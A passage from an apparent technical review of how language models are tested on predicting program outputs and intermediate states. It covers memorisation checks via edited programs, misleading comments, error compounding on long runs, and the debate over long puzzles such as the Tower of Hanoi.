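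A family of programs stops being useful for this purpose once developers train on it, which they may do without announcing it. Testers therefore need to keep some program generators private and replace them from time to time. Even then, good results on unfamiliar programs show only that the model can execute a wider range of code. To find out whether code execution is still a proxy for other reasoning after such training, testers also need to give the model new problems in words and check whether those scores have risen too.

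## Does a correct output show that the model executed the program?

A correct output doesn't by itself show that a model executed the program, since the model may have recognised the program and recalled what it usually returns. Researchers can test for this by changing the program slightly and checking whether the model's answer changes with it. Models from 2023 and 2024 often failed this check, but the reasoning models of early 2025 passed it almost perfectly on short programs. Whether models also track a program's intermediate states is less clear, because the most detailed test of this has problems.

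### Reciting a familiar result

La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B on eight sorting routines, each in a recursive and a non-recursive version. Each input was a list of 10, 20, 30 or 40 whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100. All eight routines return the same output for a given list, so a model could get every answer right by identifying the program as a sorting routine and then sorting the list by a different method.

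GPT-3.5 apparently sorted long lists without following the program. It was accurate on lists of 40 numbers, yet it wrote considerably less working for them than for shorter ones. Bubble sort makes 45 comparisons on a list of 10 and 780 on a list of 40, so a model that followed the program would have had to write far more. La Malfa and colleagues call this behaviour "lazy execution". Accuracy depended little on the length of the list or the number of steps a routine takes, and more on how well known the routine is. On less common routines, models traced the steps but failed even on short lists.

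The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether GPT-4 was lazy too. According to the main text, GPT-4 showed the same trends, but according to a caption in the appendix, it kept simulating the routine on long lists.

In one wrong answer, the model's sorted list contained the number 58 only three times, although the original list contained it four times. Bubble sort only swaps numbers, so it can't lose one. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that the model left one out because it assigned too low a probability to four 58s in a row. That would make sense if the model was composing a plausible sorted list, but it could also have dropped the number while copying the list between steps.

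They also took five well-known programs and changed each one a little. One of the originals calculates Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. Its variation calculates Padovan numbers, which add the numbers two and three places back. Given 10, the Fibonacci program returns 55 and the Padovan program returns 12. The other variations were:

- sorting a list in descending order instead of ascending order
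- adding even numbers and subtracting odd ones, instead of adding them all
- checking whether the next number is prime, instead of the number itself
- adding up only the even numbers in a Collatz sequence (which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1)

La Malfa and colleagues removed the functions' names because the names could reveal the answer. All three models were accurate on the familiar programs and much less accurate on the variations.

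Because the models were already reasoning step by step, La Malfa and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, asking the models to simulate the program instruction by instruction and report the trace after each loop iteration. This improved accuracy only marginally.

The models may have been repeating familiar results, but some of the variations were also slightly harder. Each pass through the Padovan loop updates four variables, compared with three for Fibonacci. The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. A model that answers 55 for the Padovan program is probably repeating the Fibonacci result, while an answer of 11 probably comes from an arithmetic error.

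### Changing one detail

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, counted how often models gave this kind of telltale wrong answer. They make a small edit to a program, called a mutation, that changes its output. If a model then gives the output of the unedited program, they call this reversion. Here is a made-up example:

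```
def f(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Given 4, 9 and 2, this function returns the largest number, 9. If `>` becomes `<`, it returns the smallest, 2. A model that is given the edited program and still outputs 9 has reverted to the original program's behavior. If it outputs 4, it has made some other mistake.

Yang and colleagues produce the edited programs automatically:

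1. Make every possible single edit of five kinds. An edit can change an arithmetic operator (`+` to `-`), a comparison (`<` to `<=`), a logical operator (`and` to `or`), a keyword (`continue` to `break`) or a number (1 to 0).
2. Discard any edited program that crashes, or that gives the same output as the original on the chosen input.
3. From the rest, keep the one that runs the most similar set of lines to the original, choosing at random if there is a tie.
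4. If nothing is left, drop the original program too.

Without the third step, an edit could make a program trivial, for example by making it stop at the second line.

They applied this to 112 common list functions written by GPT-4o, such as sorting, searching and merging, and to 100 list functions that no programmer would have a reason to write. To make the second set, they defined a small language of list operations and combined the operations at random, four or five levels deep. They then translated the results into Python and discarded any that crashed on the test inputs. One of these functions returns the last number in a list if the first number is greater than 1, and otherwise returns a different list without its first two numbers. A model is very unlikely to have seen this function before, so it has no usual result to repeat.

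Ten models attempted every program five times. The results for five of them, in percentages, were:

| Model | Common functions | Common, edited | Reversion on edited | Random functions | Random, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
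| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B, from 2023, did very well on common functions but got most of them wrong after a single edit. Roughly six in seven of its wrong answers were reversions, meaning they matched the output of the original function. This share is approximate because Yang and colleagues excluded yes-or-no questions, on which any wrong answer would count as a reversion, from the reversion figures. On edited random functions, only about one in seven of its wrong answers were reversions.

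Every model did about equally well on the edited and unedited versions of the random functions, so the edits didn't make programs harder in themselves. La Malfa and colleagues' variations lacked this control. DeepSeek-Coder's 91.7% on common functions was therefore a very poor guide to what it could execute, and its 45.8% on random functions was a much better one.

The problem was worse in longer programs. On common functions of around 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder's score fell by 80 points after an edit, and it reverted 77% of the time.

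Yang and colleagues also used solutions to LeetCode programming contests, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. GPT-4o scored 91.2% on the old solutions and 89.4% on the new ones, but editing the new solutions lowered its score to 79.6%. This drop suggests that memory mattered more than the small gap between old and new solutions would indicate. New programs contain many of the same patterns as old ones, so a recent date doesn't guarantee that a program is unfamiliar.

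In a further experiment, the models were given the original and edited versions side by side, without being told that either had been edited, and had to pick the one they were more confident about. o3-mini picked the original 97.4% of the time with the common functions, but only about half the time with the random ones. It evidently distinguished familiar from unfamiliar code, even though it executed both almost perfectly.

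These results answer the memorisation objection quite well for short programs and models with a reasoning mode. A model that recited familiar outputs would have failed on the edited programs, but o3-mini got 99.9% of them right by early 2025. This shows that its answers depended on the code it was given, but doesn't prove that it went through every step. It may also have been trained extensively on executing code, which testing it on edited programs can't detect.

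The objection still applies to models that don't use a reasoning mode. All seven such models in the study reverted on edited common functions, even though they wrote out their steps. A newer model might do the same with its reasoning mode off, so anyone testing models that way should include edited programs.

### Asking about values in the middle

Another way to check whether a model executed a program is to ask it about the program's variables partway through. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, combined such questions with a test of whether models can handle the same task programmed in different ways. They took 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and had seven models write solutions. After discarding solutions that were wrong, too simple or too similar, they had 255 programs, or about four per problem.

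A model passes a problem only if it predicts every output of every program for that problem, about 33 outputs on average. Gao and colleagues call the share of problems a model passes "strict output consistency." They also recorded the programs' traces and had five language models write 243 questions about intermediate values, which human experts then checked.

One question in the released data, ZJUSig's *CoRE*, uses a program that counts how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below 10,000 that are divisible by 11 or 13. The final count is 639, but the question asks for the count just after the program processes 77, which is 2. This intermediate value is much easier to work out than the final one because only about a dozen numbers up to 77 are divisible by 11 or 13. The problem comes from HumanEval, whose tests have been public for years, so a model might remember 639 without being able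 to work out the 2.

Gao and colleagues conclude that this sort of thing is common. GPT-5, when asked to answer directly, scored 84.62% on strict output consistency but only 18.96% on intermediate values. They call this "superficial execution". Asking GPT-5 to write out its steps raised its score on intermediate values to 64.93%. The scores for all eight models, in percentages, were:

| Model | Outputs, direct | Intermediate values, direct | Outputs, with steps | Intermediate values, with steps |
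|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8 | 27.7 | 51.6 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0 | 62.9 | 34.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-3 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 18.9 |

The direct scores are hard to believe as a measure of what the models understood. GPT-5 and o3 were by far the best at predicting outputs, yet they did much worse on intermediate values than Claude 3.7, which passed only 12.1% of the problems. GPT-5 and o3 also normally reason before they reply, even if the prompt doesn't ask for steps. More likely, they gave their answers in a form the marking software didn't accept. The paper includes the prompts for predicting outputs but not those for the intermediate questions, so this explanation is difficult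 to check.

With steps, seven of the eight models got between 63.0% and 67.6% of the intermediate values right, although their output scores ranged from 34.1% to 87.9%. If the intermediate-value questions measured how well a model follows a program, models with much higher output scores should do at least somewhat better on them. When a method made DeepSeek-R1 reconsider its answer twice, its output score rose from 33.0% to 72.5%, but its score on intermediate values rose only from 62.9% to 64.5%.

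Ambiguous questions would produce this pattern. If about a third of the questions had unclear wording or a wrong answer key, even a perfect model would score around 67%. One of the examples that Gao and colleagues gave the question-writing models is ambiguous. Its program adds up a table row by row and skips the rest of a row when it reaches −1. The question asks for the total at that point "given the input row [10, -1, 5]". The recorded answer is 16 because earlier rows had already brought the total to 6, but someone who considers only the row in the question would answer 10.

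The human experts who checked the questions agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But people who can see the recorded answer may not notice that a question has two reasonable readings. Comparing the models' wrong answers would be a better check. If GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek all answer 10 when the key gives 16, the question is probably flawed. If their wrong answers all differ, the models probably made real mistakes.

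Some of the weakness may well be real, since *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* also reports lower scores on intermediate states than on outputs.

CoRE's scores also don't match its stated number of problems. With 60 problems, a model can pass 50 (83.33%) or 51 (85.00%), but it can't get the reported 84.62%, which is 77 out of 91. All the other strict output scores are multiples of 1/91 too. Similarly, Gao and colleagues count 77 questions that involve arithmetic, but the scores on those questions are all multiples of 1/54. The results therefore seem to come from a different set of problems and questions than the paper describes. ZJUSig's repository also lists 60 problems, so it doesn't explain the difference. The percentages are best treated as rough until someone reruns the test on the released data.

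### Different programs for the same task

Gao and colleagues also conclude that models are inconsistent when the same task is programmed in different ways. GPT-5 got all the outputs right for 95.44% of programs but passed only 84.62% of problems. Independent errors would produce about the same gap. Each problem has 4.25 programs on average, so a model with GPT-5's accuracy on each program would get all of a problem's programs right about 82% of the time (0.9544^4.25).

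Models' uneven results on programs from different sources are better evidence of inconsistency. Models were usually best at predicting the outputs of code written by their own family. OpenAI's models, for example, scored 98.18% on programs by OpenAI's models, noticeably more than on programs by others. This pattern is hard to explain by some families writing simpler code, because simpler code should help every model.

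When a language model writes the test programs, as Code Llama did for Gu and colleagues' CRUXEval, models from the same family may have a small advantage that has nothing to do with reasoning. A tester can avoid this by having several models write the programs, or by building them at random from a list of instructions.

### Misleading comments and missing names

Yang and colleagues changed what programs do while barely changing how they look. In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed how programs look without changing what they return, so a model that executes the code should give the same answers as before.

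They used the 800 functions in CRUXEval and 479 problems from LiveCodeBench, and tested 17 models without a reasoning mode. When the models answered directly, their scores on predicting outputs fell by these amounts on average:

| Change to the program | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| Replacing names with meaningless ones | 4.6 |
| Rewriting conditions in a roundabout way | 1.6 |
| Adding code that has no effect | 6.5 |
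| All three of the above | 14.0 |
| Adding false comments | 13.5 |
| Adding statements that print false messages | 13.3 |
| Adding a false hint about the result | 11.1 |

Removing the names lowered models' scores by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench but by only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where the functions already have the uninformative name `f`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 16.8 points on LiveCodeBench. A name like `minimumCost` indicates what a function is supposed to calculate, and models apparently relied on such names as well as on the code.

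Comments affected models even more, although Python ignores them. When models answered directly, false hints lowered scores by 20% of their original value, and false comments lowered them by 24%. Writing out the steps reduced these drops to 6% and 15%. Telling the models to ignore comments didn't fully solve the problem. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its steps on LiveCodeBench, it scored 92.1% on the clean programs and 70.2% with false comments. The instruction to ignore comments raised the lower score to 82.1%.

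Most reasoning models lost little accuracy when the programs contained false hints. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 points. The exception was o3-mini with high reasoning effort, which got every LiveCodeBench problem right on the clean programs but lost 28.4 points on those with false hints.

In Yang and colleagues' test, o3-mini never reverted, so it probably could execute these programs. A false hint contradicts the model's own result, and the model may have followed the hint instead. It also wrote more than three times as much as before, and some of its replies reached the 20,000-token limit, so a few may have ended before it gave an answer.

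Results from the reasoning model QwQ-32B show more clearly that a wrong answer doesn't always mean a model failed to execute the program. False hints barely lowered its average score, but on four of the 479 problems it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these, it worked out the correct output early on, found that the hint didn't match, and went over the program repeatedly. It ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

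Programs from a simple random generator avoid these problems because they have no comments or meaningful names. Testers who use human-written code can delete the comments and replace the names with meaningless ones, unless they want to test how models handle ordinary code.

### Which shortcuts matter?

A model can legitimately skip steps when the shortcut follows from the code. In the worked example at the beginning, it can ignore everything that happened to `a0` before the line `a0 -= a0`. If a change to the code alters the correct output, the model's answer changes too. Harmful shortcuts rely on cues such as a familiar layout, a name or a comment, which can stay the same when the correct output changes.

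Similarly, a model can get the bakery program's answer, 60, by multiplying 3 weeks by 5 days by 4 loaves. If the program's last line is changed to `loaves += week`, where `week` is 0, then 1, then 2, the answer becomes 5 × (0 + 1 + 2) = 15. A model that answers 15 has worked out a new formula from the code, while one that still answers 60 was only responding to how the loops look.

A model can get a wrong answer from a correct formula if it doesn't check that the formula fits the program. One of La Malfa and colleagues' familiar programs adds up the numbers in `range(n)`. The well-known formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives 55 for *n* = 10. But in Python `range(10)` stops at 9, so the program returns 45. To get 45 from a formula, the model has to notice where the loop stops and use *n*(*n* − 1)/2 instead.

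It isn't always clear from the results whether a model used a legitimate shortcut or guessed. When La Malfa and colleagues tested models on deeply nested loops, Llama-3-70B tried to execute each instruction, while GPT-4 wrote much less and got more answers right. They describe GPT-4's approach as guessing the result through pattern matching. But GPT-4 may have found legitimate formulas for some of these loops, and finding out how often it did would require testing it on edited versions of the programs.

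False comments can lead models to legitimate shortcuts. Lam and colleagues found that false comments slightly improved models' average score for direct answers on input prediction, where many inputs can be correct. For example, if a comment wrongly claims that a loop never runs, a model may choose an empty list as the input, so that the loop doesn't run and the model can ignore it. The answer is correct, but the model has avoided the part of the program that the question was meant to test.

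Writing out every step may not be the best way to get the right output. *CWM* reports that Meta's Code World Model got 94.0% of CRUXEval's outputs right when it reasoned freely in words, and 88% when it predicted the whole trace line by line. Free reasoning took more than twice as many tokens, which may explain the difference.

Whether legitimate shortcuts are a problem depends on what the tester wants to measure. Finding a formula is a good way to work out what a program does, so shortcuts are fine in a test of that ability. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure without losing track needs programs that have no obvious formula, because a formula lets the model avoid the procedure. The tag systems that Wu and colleagues used are an example, since each step depends on the symbols left by the previous one.

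## What do longer and more realistic programs measure?

Longer and more realistic programs mostly measure how long a model can work without making a mistake. Scores also depend on arithmetic, on how much the model can write and, for real software, on its knowledge of programming libraries. Longer programs distinguish between strong models much better than short programs do, but low scores are harder to interpret.

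Researchers turned to longer programs because strong models now get nearly all the short ones right. Meta's Code World Model has scored as high as 94% on CRUXEval, and *Debugging code world models* reports that the model correctly predicted the outputs of 91.4% of the programs in HumanEval. CRUXEval has 800 output questions, so the margin of error on a score of 94% is nearly 2 points, and chance can easily change the order of two models near the top.

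Suppose a model's score falls from 95% to 60% when programs grow from 10 lines to 100. The longer programs may require reasoning that the model can't do. Or the model may handle each line as well as before but have ten times as many chances to make a mistake.

### How small errors add up

The earlier calculations for programs and stories used the formula accuracy = *p*^*n*. It assumes that a model gets each of *n* steps right with the same probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and never corrects a mistake.

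In the example, 100 lines are ten blocks of 10 lines. The model has a 95% chance of getting each block right, so its chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Length alone could therefore explain the whole drop.

Long programs also require very high accuracy at each step. To get 77% of 1,000-step programs right, a model needs to be about 99.97% accurate per step (0.77^(1/1000)).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to work out how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to 50%:

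| Accuracy per step | Steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% can complete tasks ten times as long, but the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to slow when it hasn't.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave this way. They wanted a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, so they put a dictionary in the prompt that gave common words numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which is very close to running straight-line code. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 to 25.

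Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without writing out their working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would take 69 turns to reach that point.

The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. To show this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth step. Larger models were more accurate in long conversations, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

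Steps in a program can depend on each other in other ways. A model may get all 1,000 passes of a loop right or repeat the same mistake on all of them, depending on whether it reads a line inside the loop correctly. A line like `a0 -= a0` sets `a0` to zero, which erases any earlier mistake in `a0`. A model in reasoning mode may also notice and fix an earlier error.

The formula is still useful as a baseline. If accuracy on long programs falls no faster than the formula predicts from short ones, the tester has no evidence that the long programs require a different kind of reasoning. *DuET* (2026) similarly interprets GPT-4-Turbo's falling accuracy on longer traces as the natural result of more opportunities for a mistake.

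Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The third column is the accuracy per step that the formula would require:

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

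GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the implied difference in accuracy per step is less than 0.2 percentage points. The longer list doesn't mean that GPT-5 reasons 18 times as well. Sinha and colleagues argue that failures on long tasks are often failures of execution, and that researchers shouldn't mistake them for an inability to reason.

### Nested loops

An early result on nested loops shows how easily the effect of length can be mistaken for a limit on reasoning. In tests on code alone, La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B lost the most accuracy when a program's running time grew faster than the square of its input size. They concluded that the best models of the time couldn't reliably simulate programs with cubic running time or worse.

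A single loop over *n* items makes *n* passes, two nested loops make *n*² and three make *n*³. With *n* = 5, a model that gets each pass right 99% of the time would score:

| Nested loops | Passes | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% |
| 2 | 25 | 78% |
| 3 | 125 | 28% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.2% |

This imaginary model handles every pass equally well, yet its steepest fall comes between two loops and three, where La Malfa and colleagues also found it. Their result therefore doesn't show that cubic programs require something the models lacked. A better test would vary the nesting depth and the number of passes separately. For example, three nested loops with *n* = 2 make 8 passes, while two with *n* = 5 make 25.

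### The same program with a longer run

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) comes closer to such a test by giving models the same program with two different inputs. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs are solutions to hard programming-contest problems, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one routine from a software library.

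Each case has four questions:

- What does the program output for an input that produces a shorter run?
- What does it output for an input that produces a longer run?
- What values do certain variables have partway through a loop in the longer run?
- What values do the same variables have just after that loop ends?

One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones. With its variables renamed and a few lines combined, its main part is:

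```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

The shorter input is `00110`. The loop makes five passes, and the total goes from 0 to 1, 3, 5 and 9. The longer input is `01` repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 passes and gives 251,502.

The researchers tested seven model settings from four families, with no tools. The percentages of correct answers were:

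| Model and setting | Shorter run | Longer run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
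| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Longer runs help separate strong models. Among the four high-reasoning settings, the gap between the best and worst scores is 11 points on shorter runs, 33 points on longer ones and 49 points on values inside the loop.

High reasoning raised scores by 33.1 to 55.2 points across all four questions. Models were asked only for the output in a fixed format, so those with reasoning off had little or no room to work out the answer step by step.

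The Python programs gave 2,397 pairs of answers, each pair comparing a shorter run with a longer one. The model got only the shorter run right in 528 pairs and only the longer run right in 147. Accuracy was therefore 15.9 points lower on the longer runs (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 20.1).

A model that carries out every step should rarely go from wrong to right when the run gets longer. With high reasoning, there were only 26 such reversals, compared with 339 changes from right to wrong. With minimal or no reasoning, there were 121 reversals and 189 changes from right to wrong. Perhaps some of the longer inputs happened to have answers that were easier to guess.

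### Why the drop isn't a measure of length

The researchers say these gaps don't isolate the effect of a longer run. A different input can send the program through different branches and produce larger numbers or a longer answer. The two questions about variables also change the program, specify an exact stopping point and require several values in a structured format. Any of these differences could cause a model to answer wrongly even if it followed the run correctly.

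The example program's longer input is so regular that a pattern appears after a few of the 1,002 passes. Passes that read a zero add 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on to the total, while passes that read a one always add 2, so the total is 500 × 501 + 501 × 2 = 251,502. A model may therefore answer correctly without tracing every pass, or find the pattern and still answer incorrectly because of a mistake in the multiplication.

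The question about the middle of the same run asks for the variables after 501 passes, when the total is 63,250. One pass later it is 63,252. To answer correctly, a model must find the right formula and stop at the right pass, so a lower score on this question doesn't necessarily mean the model found the final answer by a dubious method.

The researchers also tested whether longer runs produced more errors after controlling for question type, model setting, program source and the amount of data the program held at once. Doubling the length of a run raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, with a 95% interval from a 1% decrease to an 11% increase. If models made rare, independent mistakes at each step, doubling the length would roughly double the odds. However, this analysis mostly compares different programs, and a long run of a simple program can be easier than a short run of a complicated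 one.

In a small pilot on 12 of the hardest programs, GPT-5.6 Sol received a true statement about how the program's values develop, which could have replaced much of the repeated work. It got 26 of 36 answers right with the statement and 24 without it. With a different answer format, it got 24 right with or without the statement. The repeated steps may not have been the main obstacle, but 12 programs are too few to settle this.

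Models did worst on the library routine, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning solved 6 of 120 questions about it, and the other six settings solved none. Answers had to match the correct output exactly, and ignoring extra spaces and line breaks at either end would have made five more correct. Even so, nearly every model scored zero, so these questions are of little use for comparing models.

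### A dispute over longer puzzles

Researchers had already argued in 2025 about what failure on long tasks means. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

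Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles but scored almost zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although most were well below their output limits. They concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

They then gave the models the algorithm for solving the puzzle, so the models only had to carry out the steps, much as in a code execution task. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with a less famous puzzle with jumping checkers, so the models' familiarity with the Tower of Hanoi probably doesn't explain the result.

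Supplying the method should have improved the scores if finding it had been the main difficulty, so the experiment suggests that the models had trouble carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues count it as a failure of execution. Proponents of code execution benchmarks have good reason to agree with Shojaee and colleagues, since La Malfa and colleagues treat carrying out a procedure without error as part of what reasoning benchmarks require.

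Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were flawed. Shojaee and colleagues required a full list of moves, which takes about 10 tokens per move, and set a limit of 64,000 tokens for the largest replies:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
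| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the solution for 13 disks or more. Lawsen also quotes a model that said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly in under 5,000 tokens. This was a small, informal test, and it left out the work the models had failed at. A model can write a well-known program from memory without being able to carry out its steps.

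The output limit doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before 9 disks, well within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper to drop the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models made their first mistake early, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10.

An error rate of 1% per move would produce much of this pattern. The first mistake would come at around move 100 on average, and a model would solve 28% of puzzles with 7 disks, 8% with 8 and almost none with 10. But it would also solve only 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate doesn't predict.

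*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the previous moves had reached, so no single reply had to be long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. The length of a single reply therefore can't fully explain the failures, though solving the 8-disk puzzle still required 255 correct moves in total.

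Lawsen's strongest objection was about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving these cases. They have since removed them, but say that most models already failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 moves.

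When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on river-crossing puzzles, longer solutions were not necessarily harder for it to find. It had little trouble with three pairs, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, whose solutions can take 200 moves. The hardest puzzles for it had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to cross safely.

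A code execution benchmark largely avoids unsolvable items because its generator runs every program to get the answer. Output limits can still cause problems, because the working can be very long even when the answer is a single number. If a model needs 20 tokens to write down each step, a budget of 64,000 tokens covers 3,200 steps. On a longer run, the model fails unless it finds a shortcut, however reliably it carries out each step.

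Testers should therefore estimate how much output a model needs to work through a program before they use it, and count replies cut off by the output limit separately from wrong answers. *Debugging code world models* does this for CRUXEval. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), models had to judge whether a program satisfied a given property. In reasoning mode, their accuracy dropped sharply on programs of 201 to 400 lines because they reached the output limit before giving a verdict.

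The researchers can't rule out this problem in the October 2026 results, because they had no record of how many tokens each model used or why it stopped. About 11% of all replies broke the required format, and most of those counted as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning broke it 18 times in 1,600 replies, compared with 396 times for GLM-5.3 and 429 for Qwen3.8-27B with high reasoning. Some of the gap between these models may therefore come from unfinished or badly formatted answers.

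### Code from real projects

Code from real projects can be hard even when it runs for only a few steps. It may take complicated objects as input, call functions in other files and depend on libraries whose code isn't in the prompt.

*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* compares such code with the programs in four earlier benchmarks, including CRUXEval and HumanEval. The researchers measured each problem in nine ways, including how deeply its loops and conditions are nested, how many library functions it calls and how many variables it has. A problem went into the harder group if it was in the top quarter on at least six of the nine measures, and into the easier group if it was in the bottom quarter on at least six. No problem from the four earlier benchmarks was in the harder group.

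Ten model settings attempted 250 problems from each group. Their average scores were:

| Task | Easier group | Harder group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | 72.3% | 36.1% |
| Predicting an input | 65.6% | 28.2% |

Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at predicting outputs, fell from 78.4% to 44.4%. A high score on CRUXEval-style programs is therefore a fairly weak indicator of how well a model can predict what real software will do. But none of the nine measures counts how many steps a program executes, so the drop can't be attributed simply to difficulty tracking long executions.

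Strict marking explains part of the drop. An object in a real program can have many properties, and a model had to get all of them right to earn any credit. With partial credit for each correct property, the average score for predicting inputs fell by 17 points between the two groups, from 77.9% to 60.8%, compared with 37 points under strict marking. Partial credit made much less difference for predicting outputs, where the score still fell by about 33 points.

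Reasoning modes added only about 5 points here, far less than in the October 2026 study, probably because all the models received a worked example and an instruction to go step by step. Even those with reasoning off could therefore write out their working. Some of the comparison models also used low reasoning effort instead of none.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) uses questions about whole software projects. In the median case, the program calls 28 different functions across seven files and executes nearly 4,000 lines. On questions about the program's state during a single test, the best of five models scored 48.1%, and the average was 25.5%.

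A model that traced 4,000 lines one by one would need about 99.98% accuracy on each line to score 48%. It seems more likely that the models found the small part of the code that affected the answer and ignored the rest, which is a different skill from the one a long straight-line program tests. *CodeSense* (2025) also uses real code, in Python, C and Java, but its questions cover smaller details of what happens within a function, which makes it easier to tell what a model got wrong.

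In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual task. They gave models the sequence of lines a program had run, called its path, and asked for an input that would make the program take exactly the same path. If a loop over a list ran six times, for example, the model can infer that the list has six items. The 509 paths came from solutions to LeetCode problems and averaged 233 steps, including 103 points where the program checked a condition or continued a loop.

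The best of 14 models, o4-mini, found a correct input for 65.6% of the paths. The best model without a reasoning mode, GPT-4.1, managed 46.8%. The gap depended on the length of the path:

- **Fewer than 10 branch points:** Ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models.
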